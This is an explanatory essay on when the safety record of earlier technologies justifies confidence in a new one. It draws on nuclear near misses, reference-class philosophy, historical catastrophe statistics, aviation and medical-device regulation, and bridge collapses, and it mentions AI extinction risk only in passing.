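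The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Some natural risks may have grown because of how people now live. A government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, for instance, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The 200,000-year record also provides no evidence about the danger of a technology that nobody had during that time.

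Testing for exposure means counting only the years or uses in which the hazard existed in its present form, then calculating the highest risk at which a clean record would be unsurprising. If a clean record counts as unsurprising when it had at least a 10% chance of occurring, a technology introduced five years ago could have a yearly risk of more than a third.

### Nuclear near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *What Are the Odds?* (2013), a commentary on nuclear risk, Carl Lundgren asks whether humanity survived the Cold War because deterrence made war improbable or mainly because of good luck. We cannot tell from the outcome alone, because even if the risk had been 1% a year since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 53%.

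The engineer Martin Hellman treats 66 years without a nuclear war as 66 coin tosses that all came up tails. He proposes looking at how each coin landed as well as which side came up. If every coin had fallen flat at once, that would be extra evidence that the coin strongly favours tails, but if some teetered on their edge first, the coin is probably less biased than the count alone suggests. The coin teetered in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

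*Nuclear close calls*, a list on Kris Yotam's wiki, includes an incident from that crisis. American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Its captain, who had been out of contact with Moscow for days, mistook the charges for real ones, feared that war had begun and ordered the use of a nuclear torpedo. The crew did not fire it, and accounts differ on why.

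A study from the London institute Chatham House, which Science 2.0 reported in *There Have Been 13 Nuclear Weapon Near-Misses Since 1962*, counted 13 near misses. If each had a 10% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a 25% chance that all 13 ended harmlessly. Their harmless outcomes are therefore weak evidence that such incidents are safe. The true number is probably higher, because governments keep many incidents secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the public list gives only a lower bound.

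Near misses also have a reassuring interpretation. *Less Hollywood More Car Crash*, an article from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, argues that a false alarm has to pass through several stages before it becomes a war, and that people usually stay calm at each stage. Vice reported 43 to 255 false alarms a year between 1977 and 1983. That makes at least 301 in seven years, and none started a war, so the 3/n shortcut puts the risk from each below about 1%. But with 43 alarms a year, a 1% risk from each would still mean a 35% chance of war every year. A large number of harmless alarms lowers the estimated risk per alarm, but it also means more occasions for something to go wrong.

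A near miss is more or less reassuring depending on why it ended well. If a safeguard prevented the accident and would prevent the next one, the incident is some evidence that the system works. If it ended well because of who happened to be on duty, it is evidence of danger. A count that mixes both kinds of near miss could be used to argue that the technology is safe or that it is dangerous.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ widely. Hellman's 2008 estimate, cited by CRASSH, was a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year that a crisis like the Cuban one would produce a nuclear war. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) cites another estimate, which put the risk of accidental war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7% per year, with 90% confidence. The absence of such a war so far helps rule out only the highest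 rates in that range. If the risk were a constant 7% a year, the chance of no such war since 1962 would be about 1%, compared with 73% if it were 0.5% a year.

These estimates are for war, which would not necessarily cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's odds would put the extinction risk in 1962 at more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes. They assumed the one-in-a-thousand figure, which can't be checked against experience because there have been no large nuclear wars.

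### Learning from small failures

People made many of the technologies in the record safer only after accidents. When boilers burst, engineers built better boilers. After several disasters with passenger airships, people largely gave them up. The record therefore measures technologies together with the corrections that people made to them, and a critic can argue that it does not carry over to a technology that leaves no room for correction:

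1. Earlier technologies avoided catastrophe partly because people learned from their failures.
2. They could learn because the failures left survivors, who had time to find the cause.
3. The first serious failure of the new technology would kill everyone.
4. So nobody could learn from it, and past success at learning is no reason to expect safety.

Rowe and Beard quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world are "not amenable to experimental verification – or at least ...".

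Deliberate safeguards raise a similar problem. In a passage he contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo lists the hole in the ozone layer and nuclear war as real threats that people averted by cooperating. He wrote the list from memory and counts both as threats to human existence, which is doubtful for the ozone layer. His examples still support the weaker claim that some technologies look harmless in the record because people acted on a warning. Ignoring the next warning because of that record would remove one of the causes of the record. Rowe and Beard note the same feedback when people overestimate a risk, since they then work harder against it, which lowers it.

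The usual answer to the argument about final failures is to deny its third premise. Most things that can fail badly also fail in small ways, earlier and more often. Even with nuclear weapons, there were warnings that people survived and acted on. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and after a false alert the American air defence command changed its alarm system to prevent another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines a related argument about AI, which it calls the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* says the machines people build tend to break when run at full power, often while they are still prototypes, and expects the same of a rogue AI.

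The strength of this answer depends on what share of failures would be final and how many failures people need before they have made the technology safe. Suppose they need ten. If one failure in a hundred is final, they have a 90% chance of getting through all ten. If one in ten is final, the chance falls to 35%. The critic's third premise is the extreme case, in which the first failure is always final and the chance is zero. The critic doesn't need this premise, which few people would defend for every kind of failure, because one final failure in ten would be bad enough.

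Small failures also have to be of the right kind to prepare people for a large one. Engineers learn from a prototype's breakdowns how to make it more reliable, but a hydrogen bomb is most dangerous when it works. If the feared catastrophe comes from a machine that works well and does something harmful, fixing ordinary breakdowns is poor practice for preventing it, and may even bring it closer by making the machine more capable. People also have to notice the small failure, trace it to its cause and correct it before a large one follows.

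The test is to describe a failure that has the same cause as the feared catastrophe but is small enough for people to survive, and to say how they would notice it and how long they would have to respond. If such failures have already happened and people have fixed their cause, the record of earlier technologies is a better guide to the new one. If nobody can describe one, humanity's past success at correcting its mistakes gives little reassurance. This weakens the argument from the record but doesn't show that a catastrophe will happen, because people may still get the technology right on the first attempt.

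## Deciding whether the new property is relevant

Every technology has some property that its predecessors lacked, so nobody could learn anything from past inventions if any new property were enough to disregard their record. But if no property were enough, nobody could recognise an invention as more dangerous than those before it. Judging the reply from novelty therefore requires a way to tell relevant properties from irrelevant ones.

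### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the *reference class problem*. A single event belongs to many classes, and an outcome may have a different frequency in each. *Statistical Explanation* (Salmon 1971) gives an example with two urns. The left one holds only red balls, and the right one holds equal numbers of red, white and blue. If the next draw will come from the right urn, it belongs to the series of draws from that urn, of which one third are red. But it can also belong to a series of draws that alternate between the urns, of which two thirds are red.

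Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised people to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon objects that narrowness and reliability conflict, because a narrower class usually has fewer cases and so less reliable statistics. For example, the commuter who counted only snowy days had fewer days to judge from.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats it as a degree of belief, for instance, still has to decide which facts about the case to consider. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that people who make many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem, but that these tools cannot solve it for an individual case. For example, an insurer can try several ways of grouping its customers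 and keep the one that best predicts their claims. Nobody can do that with a single new technology, especially if the feared outcome would leave no one alive to compare the groupings.

### Dividing a class only by what changes the frequency

Salmon's own rule is to narrow a class by every known feature that changes the frequency of the outcome, and by no others. A property C is *statistically relevant* to an outcome B within a class A if

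P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A)

We estimate John Smith's chance of being alive in ten years from his age, sex, occupation and health, because the chance is different for Americans in general, for 42-year-old American men, for steeplejacks among those men, and for those steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer. We ignore his eye colour and licence plate number, because steeplejacks with lung cancer die at the same rate whatever those are.

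Salmon calls a class *homogeneous* if nobody could divide it in a relevant way without already knowing which members had the outcome. His rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case.

The reference class should be broad because irrelevant divisions discard evidence. With 100 harmless technologies, Laplace's rule puts the risk from the next one at 1/102, or 0.98%. Suppose someone counts only the 50 whose inventors, like the new one's, were born between January and June. The estimate rises to 1/52, or 1.9%. If they then count only the 25 whose inventors also share the new inventor's eye color, it rises to 1/27, or 3.7%. After enough divisions the class contains no past technologies, and the rule puts the risk of extinction at 1/2, although the person has learned nothing about the technology.

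The rule is hard to apply when the record contains no catastrophes. If an outcome never occurs in a class, its frequency is zero in every part of the class, and Salmon accepts that such a class is homogeneous. But his definition concerns the frequency in an endless series, and a hundred harmless cases don't establish that this frequency is zero. A property could therefore be relevant to extinction even though no technology has caused it. Salmon uses a separate term, *epistemically homogeneous*, for a class that people know or suspect to be mixed but don't know how to divide. In his example, some streptococcus infections respond to penicillin and others don't, and doctors may believe that the difference has a cause without knowing what it is. The class of past technologies is homogeneous in this weaker sense at best.

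The rule can give two answers even when all the frequencies are known. Salmon imagines an urn from which red comes up on a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three-quarters of the even-numbered ones. The second draw belongs to both series, and since 2 is the only even prime, no other draw can show which frequency applies. An engineered virus similarly belongs to two classes. It is an invention, and no invention has caused human extinction. It is also a new pathogen, and epidemics have several times killed more than 1% of humanity. Choosing between these classes requires knowing how the virus spreads and what stops it.

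### The facts behind an induction

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that every sound induction depends on background knowledge of this kind. He compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do.

They have the same form, but chemists rely on the first and would be foolish to rely on the second. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which melt at different temperatures. Norton calls the fact that justifies an induction its *material postulate*. He holds that no general rule can replace such facts, because a rule vague enough to apply everywhere can't separate good inductions from bad ones. For instance, a rule that things must be "uniform" helps only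 if we know in which respects bismuth is uniform and wax isn't.

People who know the fact can also see where the induction might fail. Norton writes only that elements are "generally" uniform, because some, such as sulphur, exist in several forms with different melting points. Someone who knows this will check a sample's form before predicting its melting point. To reduce the risk in an induction, Norton advises investigating the evidence for the fact behind it. He later developed the theory in a book, *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021).

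The argument from the record has the same form as both of Norton's examples. It infers that the next technology will be harmless because some earlier ones were. "Technology" looks more like "wax" than "bismuth", since it covers ploughs as well as glucose monitors. But a mixed category can still support an induction if its members share the feature that matters. Waxes melt at different temperatures, yet they all burn because they all consist of hydrocarbons. A defender of the argument therefore needs to identify something technologies share that keeps them from causing extinction.

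Agreement on that fact may not end the dispute. In *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a reply to Norton, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the main controversies about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims, which the facts of a case do not settle. Two people could agree on what made earlier technologies safe and on how strong the evidence for it is, but one could demand much stronger evidence before relying on it because the stakes are so high. Norton's account still helps them separate that disagreement from one about the technology.

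### What kept earlier technologies from catastrophe

Three facts could plausibly explain why past technologies have not caused a catastrophe: most technologies have local effects, most depend on people to operate them, and most do their damage slowly enough for people to react.

| Fact | How it limits the harm | A property that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Local effects | An explosion, leak or collapse harms only people nearby | The technology copies itself, or its effects spread through the air or oceans |
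| Dependence on operators | A machine stops when people stop fuelling, repairing or directing it | It can keep running or spreading without people |
| Time to react | People notice the harm and stop it before it is complete | The harm is complete within hours, or stays hidden until it is too late |

To decide whether a new property is relevant, someone can then proceed as follows:

1. Name the fact that kept earlier technologies from causing catastrophe.
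2. Give evidence that this fact made the difference, such as cases where it was missing and the harm was greater.
3. Explain how the new property removes or weakens it.
4. Check whether other facts would still prevent the catastrophe.

A telephone in a new colour fails at the third step because the colour changes none of the three facts. A more powerful quarry explosive also fails there. It is more dangerous than earlier ones, but it still harms only people nearby and needs someone to set it off, and its makers still have time to learn from accidents.

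Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, had a relevant new property. Earlier refrigerants could poison the people in a kitchen, but chlorofluorocarbons spread through the whole atmosphere, so their effects were no longer local. The other two protections remained. Factories had to keep making the chemicals, and the damage took decades to build up, which gave governments time to agree to stop production. A new property can therefore be relevant without being enough for a catastrophe. A technology that removes all three protections is more worrying than one that dramatically removes a single protection.

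For thousands of years, the Atlantic kept the diseases of Europe, Africa and Asia away from the Americas. Ocean-going ships removed that protection. Their relevant property was that they connected populations the ocean had separated, so they could carry infected people to populations with no immunity. In the European colonization of the Americas, disease killed more people than war did. Someone in 1490 who judged ships by their direct effects would have thought of shipwrecks and naval guns, which harm only the people near them, and missed the danger from disease.

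Biology offers a better check on the method, because many species have gone extinct and many others have survived similar threats. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives two reasons why most predators do not exterminate their prey. Prey evolve defences as predators improve, and when prey become rare the predators usually starve, which lets the prey recover. A predator therefore tends to cause extinctions only if it arrives among prey that have not adapted to it and it can live on other species while one dies out.

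Human hunters met both conditions in much of the world. Mammal extinctions were least severe in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and far more severe in the Americas and Australia, where they had not. A varied diet sounds much less alarming than sharp teeth, but it let humans keep hunting a species as it became scarce, when predators that depended on that species would have declined.

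The same reasoning applies to diseases. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect, so new diseases rarely drive a species to extinction. Steinhardt cites research on the exceptions, which tend to be pathogens that stay infectious for a long time or also live in a less vulnerable species. Lethality alone is therefore a poor guide to extinction risk.

People can still apply the method badly. They may name the wrong fact, or miss one because it was always there. They may also assert that the new property removes a protection without saying how, which is AgentMa's complaint about the claim that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. New properties can also add protections, so someone who looks only for the protections removed will judge every invention more dangerous than the last.

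### What past causes of mass death had in common

In his main study, Steinhardt looked for relevant properties in the history of disasters. No technology has caused human extinction, so he studied events that killed a large share of humanity. He combined Wikipedia's lists of such events and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. This gave him 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters.

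He then kept only the events that killed at least 1% in less than a decade. That left 17 events: 8 famines, 5 wars and 4 epidemics. Eleven occurred after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, he estimates a rate of 0.2% a year, or once in five centuries.

The second estimate comes from a curve that he fitted to the data, in which a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent. At that rate, we would expect only one disaster that kills a tenth of humanity since 1500, which is too few for a direct count to give a reliable figure. The curve also can't extend to disasters that kill everyone, because it would put the rate of extinction at 0.02% a year, or once in 5,000 years, which is far too high for a species that has lasted 200,000 years. Unless the danger is recent, something must stop disasters that kill a tenth of humanity from growing into disasters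 that kill everyone. A property may therefore be relevant to the smaller disaster without being relevant to extinction.

Steinhardt also studied the extinction of other species and grouped the causes of both kinds of disaster:

- natural events that affect a whole region or the whole world, such as changes in climate
- new and highly adapted organisms that reproduce, such as pathogens and invasive species
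- coordinated groups of humans who want resources, land or power

His explanation is that a cause of global harm must either start at a global scale or have a way to reach it, and that reproduction and coordination are ways to reach it. This supports the idea that local effects were an important protection. Dependence on human operators looks like a weaker protection, at least against disasters that kill 1%, because in wars people operate weapons on purpose. Time to react helps only those who are able and willing to use it. Famines usually develop over months or years, yet they account for almost half of the 17 fast catastrophes.

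The causes also worked together. In the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate drove infected rodents towards people in Asia, while famine weakened the population of Europe. A technology could therefore contribute to a catastrophe even if it could not cause one alone, and testing it in isolation would not reveal this.

Finding a property that disasters have in common is not enough to show that it is relevant, because harmless cases may share it. If the driver of the 8:10 wore a cap on all ten days when the train was late, the commuter learns nothing unless the driver went without it on some punctual days. Most new diseases and wars kill far less than 1% of humanity, so reproduction and coordination can be only part of what makes a cause dangerous. To show relevance in Salmon's sense, Steinhardt would have to count the harmless cases too and compare the frequencies. His account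 of why most predators and pathogens do not cause extinctions helps somewhat, because it explains harmless cases as well as harmful ones, but it gives no frequencies.

### Whether deaths from new weapons count

Steinhardt infers that the "mere presence of technology" cannot raise the risk far above the historical rate, because people have introduced many technologies and none caused a catastrophe by his definition. He suggests looking instead for technologies that share properties with the causes above, and believes AI has several of those properties.

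His claim that no technology caused a catastrophe depends partly on how he sorted the deaths. He considered using data on technological disasters but left them out because the death tolls were much smaller than those of wars, famines and epidemics. Those data cover accidents such as explosions and dam failures, whereas people killed when a bomber attacks a city count as war deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population in six years, and aircraft, tanks and industrial explosives caused a large share of the deaths. Even his own categories are hard to separate, and his list of 85 events includes the Taiping Rebellion twice, as a war and as a famine.

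There are also good reasons not to attribute all of these deaths to new weapons. The Mongols killed an enormous number of people with horses and bows. Many deaths in the Taiping Rebellion came from drought, famine and disease rather than fighting. The armies of 1939 would still have fought without aircraft, though fewer civilians would probably have died. The number of deaths due to a new weapon is the number that occurred minus the number that would have occurred with the old ones, and nobody knows the second number.

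Trends over time give some support to Steinhardt's claim. Two statistical tests showed no clear evidence that the rate of catastrophes changed between 1500 and 1900, even though technology advanced a great deal. The counts are small, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate change. The recorded rate was much higher from 1850 to 1950, but he suspects that this is because people kept better records, since even famines seemed to become more common. The rate fell after 1950. Five major wars occurred in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, although weapons had become far more destructive. Famines fell from nine to one, and he thinks a plausible reason is that people produced and stored food better. The overall rate could therefore have stayed steady even if some technologies caused deaths, because others prevented them.

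If the threshold for a catastrophe is the death of 1% of humanity, deaths from new weapons should count against the claim that no technology has caused one. Counting even one of the 100 technologies in the worked example as a catastrophe would double Laplace's estimate for that threshold, from 1/102 to 2/102. But these deaths don't show that novelty in general is dangerous. Steinhardt's rate of 2% a year already includes the wars, and his recommended method handles weapons quite well. Weapons make coordinated groups of humans deadlier, so unlike bicycles and refrigerators, they resemble a known cause of mass death.

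### How the choice of species changes the estimate

People who agree on the facts can still get very different estimates by choosing different reference classes. Freitas-Groff shows this with the arrival of a species more intelligent than those around it. About 50% of megafauna (large animal) species went extinct in the period after humans reached them. If humans are the reference class, we would therefore estimate that such a newcomer destroys 50% of existing species.

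But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the seven other living species have caused no extinctions. Averaging over all eight species gives 6.25%, and averaging over the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. He repeats the calculation for genera, which are groups of related species, and for other sets of victims.

| What went extinct, or will on current projections | Humans alone | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
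|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, within the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

In the second row, the ape average covers 4 genera and the primate average covers 72. For megafauna species, the highest estimate is 450 times the lowest, and the two differ only in how many harmless species are in the same class as humans.

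The 6.25% figure is an average over the great apes, one of which destroyed half of species while the others destroyed none. It suits someone who knows only that the newcomer resembles some great ape, but not which one. Under Salmon's rule, anyone who knows more should divide the class further, because humans differ from gorillas in ways that affected the outcome. Steinhardt notes that humans could live on many foods in many environments, coordinated well, and used tools. The 6.25% figure is too low for a newcomer that shares those traits, and even 0.11% may be too high for one that doesn't.

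Intelligence by itself may not be the relevant trait. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Data on invasive mammals similarly suggest that a newcomer's diet matters more than its novelty. Freitas-Groff roughly estimates that each new mammal predator on an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores did not raise it.

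The 50% figure is also a share of the victims of only one newcomer, so it measures how destructive humans were rather than how often newcomers are destructive. Dividing the class cannot remove this limitation. The victims also varied in how vulnerable they were. Steinhardt cites a study finding that more intelligent mammals were less likely to go extinct in the same period, which suggests that humans might fare better against a newcomer than mammoths did.

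Freitas-Groff combined these measures with several others to estimate the effect of a newcomer over fifty years. His weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7%, and his weighted geometric mean, which is less affected by the largest values, is 0.52%. So even someone who accepts all of his classes and weights must still choose between the two means, which changes the estimate by a factor of about thirteen.

### Reference class tennis

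Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis". One side proposes a class in which disasters are rare, the other proposes one in which they are common, and the exchange gives no way to decide who is right. For example, one side can cite the hundred harmless inventions and the other can cite Alexander's dozen extinct human species. The critics conclude that people end up relying on the same intuitions that base rates were supposed to replace.

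Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates can still indicate a reasonable range. His own range for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Comparing classes also shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who gives most weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI than someone who gives most weight to other suspected causes of extinction. He encourages people to start from these estimates and adjust them in light of other arguments.

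The last part of the reply is the strongest because it returns the discussion to the technology. If a low estimate requires assuming that a new technology resembles gorillas more than humans, people can examine that assumption by asking which traits made humans destructive and whether the technology has them. His range still depends on the classes he happened to think of, and it spans a factor of more than a thousand, which leaves much room for disagreement.

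Some critics would allow predictions from base rates only when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other. This rule works well for predictions about Christmas shopping, but it doesn't specify which differences count. If a new reactor lacked the feature that stopped older reactors from overheating, their record would be a bad guide to its safety, even if it resembled them in every other way.

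Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "the outside view", which originally meant forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo recommends that people name the particular method they are using instead, because the phrase is easy to abuse and its meaning has expanded too far. Someone making the inductive argument from past technologies would then state which technologies are in the class, what they have in common with the new one, and why that common feature should keep the new one from causing extinction.

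## Learning from how engineers and regulators treat new features

Manufacturers constantly change designs that have good safety records, and someone has to decide how much of the old record still applies. Regulators can't make manufacturers prove every new model safe from scratch, but nor can they let them rely on the record of a design they have since changed. In at least three fields, regulators or standards bodies have written rules for this decision.

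### Three rules for when an old record stops counting

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new aircraft against general airworthiness regulations, which reflect experience with earlier designs. Under 14 C.F.R. § 21.16, the FAA must add *special conditions* if it finds that those regulations lack adequate or appropriate safety standards "because of a novel or unusual design feature". The rule applies only if the feature makes the existing standards inadequate, so novelty alone isn't enough. The special conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to the one in the regulations. The manufacturer can then no longer get approval just by meeting the old standards, even though the FAA does not assume that the feature is dangerous.

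The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Cessna 525 covers a company's plan to add winglets and an active system that reduces the load on the wings. Whether the modified wing is strong enough depends partly on whether the system works, which isn't true of an ordinary wing.

American aviation rules also let a manufacturer rely on part of an aircraft's existing record after modifying it. For airliners that fly far from any airport, the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* includes a route to approval that requires the maker of a new two-engine airliner to track and fix problems for at least the world fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours. A maker that only modifies an approved aircraft can get permission to track problems in the changed systems alone, provided neither the aircraft nor the engine needs a new certificate.

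The second rule covers medical devices. Most makers who need a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use a route called 510(k), in which they show that a device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. According to *Substantial Equivalence Explained*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the maker must also show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that fails the test goes into Class III, the most tightly controlled class. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), devices in that class typically need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is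 safe and effective.

A 1976 House committee report, quoted in the FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, recommended reading "substantially equivalent" narrowly where safety required it, but not where the differences between devices were unrelated to safety. This is close to Salmon's rule for dividing a reference class. The trigger is a new kind of question, so a larger risk of a familiar kind may not be enough. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* covers devices that carry more risk than the predicate but offer more benefit.

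IEC 61508, the third rule, is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers normally have to develop such systems by the standard's own procedures. They can also use a component that someone developed in another way if they show that it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) lists what they need as a minimum, including:

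- a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones
- recorded hours of use
- evidence that the new application is clearly comparable with the old one
- evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and changes to the product

Omron, a maker of industrial controls, adds in its summary of the standard's clauses that assessors must consider how novel the design is and how bad a failure would be. The approval then covers only the functions and interfaces that meet the conditions. The hours must also come from a specific version of the component, as Process Online's *Proven in prior use* points out, so hours logged before a software update do not count toward the updated version.

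| Rule | When the old record is not enough | What the maker or user must then supply |
|---|---|---|
| Special conditions (aircraft) | A novel feature makes the existing standards inadequate | Proof of meeting new standards that give equivalent safety |
| Substantial equivalence (medical devices) | The use is different, or the technology raises different questions of safety | Usually, evidence that the new device itself is safe and effective |
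| Proven in use (safety systems) | Always, until the user shows that the record is good, long and comparable | Failure data, hours of use and evidence of comparability |

The rules differ in who has the burden of proof. The FAA applies its old standards unless it finds them inadequate, whereas a 510(k) applicant has to show equivalence, and the user of an IEC 61508 component starts with no credit for the component's record. People who argue about whether a new technology is "different" often disagree about the burden of proof without noticing. One person expects the critic to show that the new property matters, while the other expects the defender to show that the record is comparable.

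### Bridges that outgrew their record

Bridge engineers have often relied for too long on a design's past success. In 1846 a government inspector approved a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, although he disliked its design of cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties. According to the engineering historian James Sutherland, quoted by Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the inspector virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be successful. The Dee Bridge, the longest of its type with a span of almost 100 feet, collapsed in 1847.

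Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker studied this and other collapses in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977). They examined 143 accidents and picked out the Dee Bridge, the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), the Tacoma Narrows Bridge (1940) and several box-girder bridges around 1970. As Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, reports, they found that the engineers had made these bridges as strong as accepted practice required. The cause of failure was "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". It came about in the same way each time:

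1. In early bridges of a given type, some effect, such as the wind's tendency to make the deck oscillate, was too small to matter.
2. The bridges succeeded, and engineers made later ones longer or more slender.
3. Engineers gradually forgot the reasons for the design method and the limits within which it was valid.
4. At a larger scale, the minor effect became the dominant one and destroyed a bridge.

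The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows how a good safety record can lead to a failure. Suspension bridges had failed in the wind since 1818, so in the 1850s John Roebling and other designers added trusses and extra cables to stiffen the deck. These worked so well that by the 1900s a failure from wind seemed very unlikely. Designers took the success of stiffened bridges as evidence that bridges did not need stiffening, and began to leave the trusses and cables out. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and its span was more than twice as long relative to its width. A wind of 42 miles per hour brought it down in 1940.

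The FAA's rule might not have caught this, because the lack of a truss is not obviously a new feature if each suspension bridge is only slightly lighter than the last. A change of scale can be a relevant new property even when no part is new. An inspector would have done better to ask whether the design was still within the range that earlier bridges had tested. There were also warnings. Several suspension bridges had already moved in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge had oscillated enough to threaten its structure.

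In a book reviewed in *Failed Bridges* (Happy Pontist, 2010), the engineer Scheer found hardly any bridge collapses that a more detailed calculation would have prevented. In many cases, the engineers had never considered what destroyed the bridge.

### A hip implant and its 95 ancestors

The case of the ASR, an artificial hip whose ball and socket were both metal, has a different cause. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh et al., 2013) traced the predicates, the earlier devices on which the FDA had based its clearance, back through their own predicates and found 95 different devices. Many devices that serve as predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results.

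The ASR itself was "never shown to be safe and effective", according to a paper quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. After nine months, the Australian joint registry already showed that patients with an ASR needed repeat operations more often than patients with conventional hips, and the gap later grew much wider. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

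The bridges' record of success was real, although it no longer applied. The implant had mostly a record of approvals, because a maker could cite an earlier device that the FDA had cleared even if nobody had checked how its patients fared. People who appeal to a technology's predecessors should ask whether anyone measured how well those predecessors worked.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate over a chain of comparisons, even if every predecessor has a good record. Suppose each device is 10% more likely to fail than the one before, a difference that a small study would easily miss. After ten steps, the newest device is 2.6 times as likely to fail as the first, although it looks equivalent to its immediate predecessor. Makers could also cite parts of earlier devices, so a new device could be cleared based on precedents for its separate components, even if no patient had ever carried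 that combination.

Requiring new evidence helps only if the evidence is good. Rita Redberg of UCSF, the senior author of the hip study, said that even the stricter premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials (UCSF, 2013).

### Looking for a denominator

A defender of the argument from the record can object that people study these cases because they failed. People rarely write papers about a bridge that was slightly longer than its predecessors and stood for a century. To find out how often a good record is misleading, we would need to compare the failure rate of all designs that went beyond their predecessors with that of designs that didn't.

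The studies of structural accidents don't allow this comparison. Sibly and Walker looked at accidents, and Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, scored 23 major accidents on their possible causes but only one structure that was still standing.

For box girder bridges, we at least know roughly how many were built. Firth's *Learning from history* mentions dozens of similar bridges from the period when the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne collapsed, killing 35 people, and the Cleddau Bridge in Wales collapsed, killing 4. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* describes two other collapses, one of which the East German government kept secret from 1973 until after the Berlin Wall came down. Even if there were 100 such bridges, four collapses would be a failure rate of 4%, which is terrible for bridges. Because of the secrecy, engineers were also trying to learn from an incomplete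 list of failures.

The denominator for 510(k) is much larger. Shapiro writes in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of the system, that about 98% of the devices that need premarket review reach the market by this route. With so many devices, a few bad ones are unsurprising, and one hip implant can't show that the rule usually fails. But Shapiro's percentage doesn't measure how often the devices cause harm. Even a comparison of harm between the two routes would mislead unless it adjusted for risk, because the riskiest devices tend to go through premarket approval.

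The size of a departure from precedent is also a poor guide to its risk. When engineers built the Forth Bridge in Scotland, cantilevers of that size were relatively unfamiliar, and they made it massive. It succeeded at once. The Quebec Bridge was to have a main span less than 6% longer than the Forth's, and it fell during construction, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. Novelty was not the only cause; the chief engineer also never visited the site.

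Another way to deal with selection is to use the pattern to make a prediction. Sibly and Walker noted that the five sets of failures came about 30 years apart, but offered this only as "a point for discussion". In 1993 Petroski extended the cycle and speculated that a bridge would fail dramatically around 2000, most probably a cable-stayed bridge, a type that was becoming longer and more slender. No such bridge had failed in this way by 2012, when Brady wrote, although several had shaken badly enough for engineers to fit dampers.

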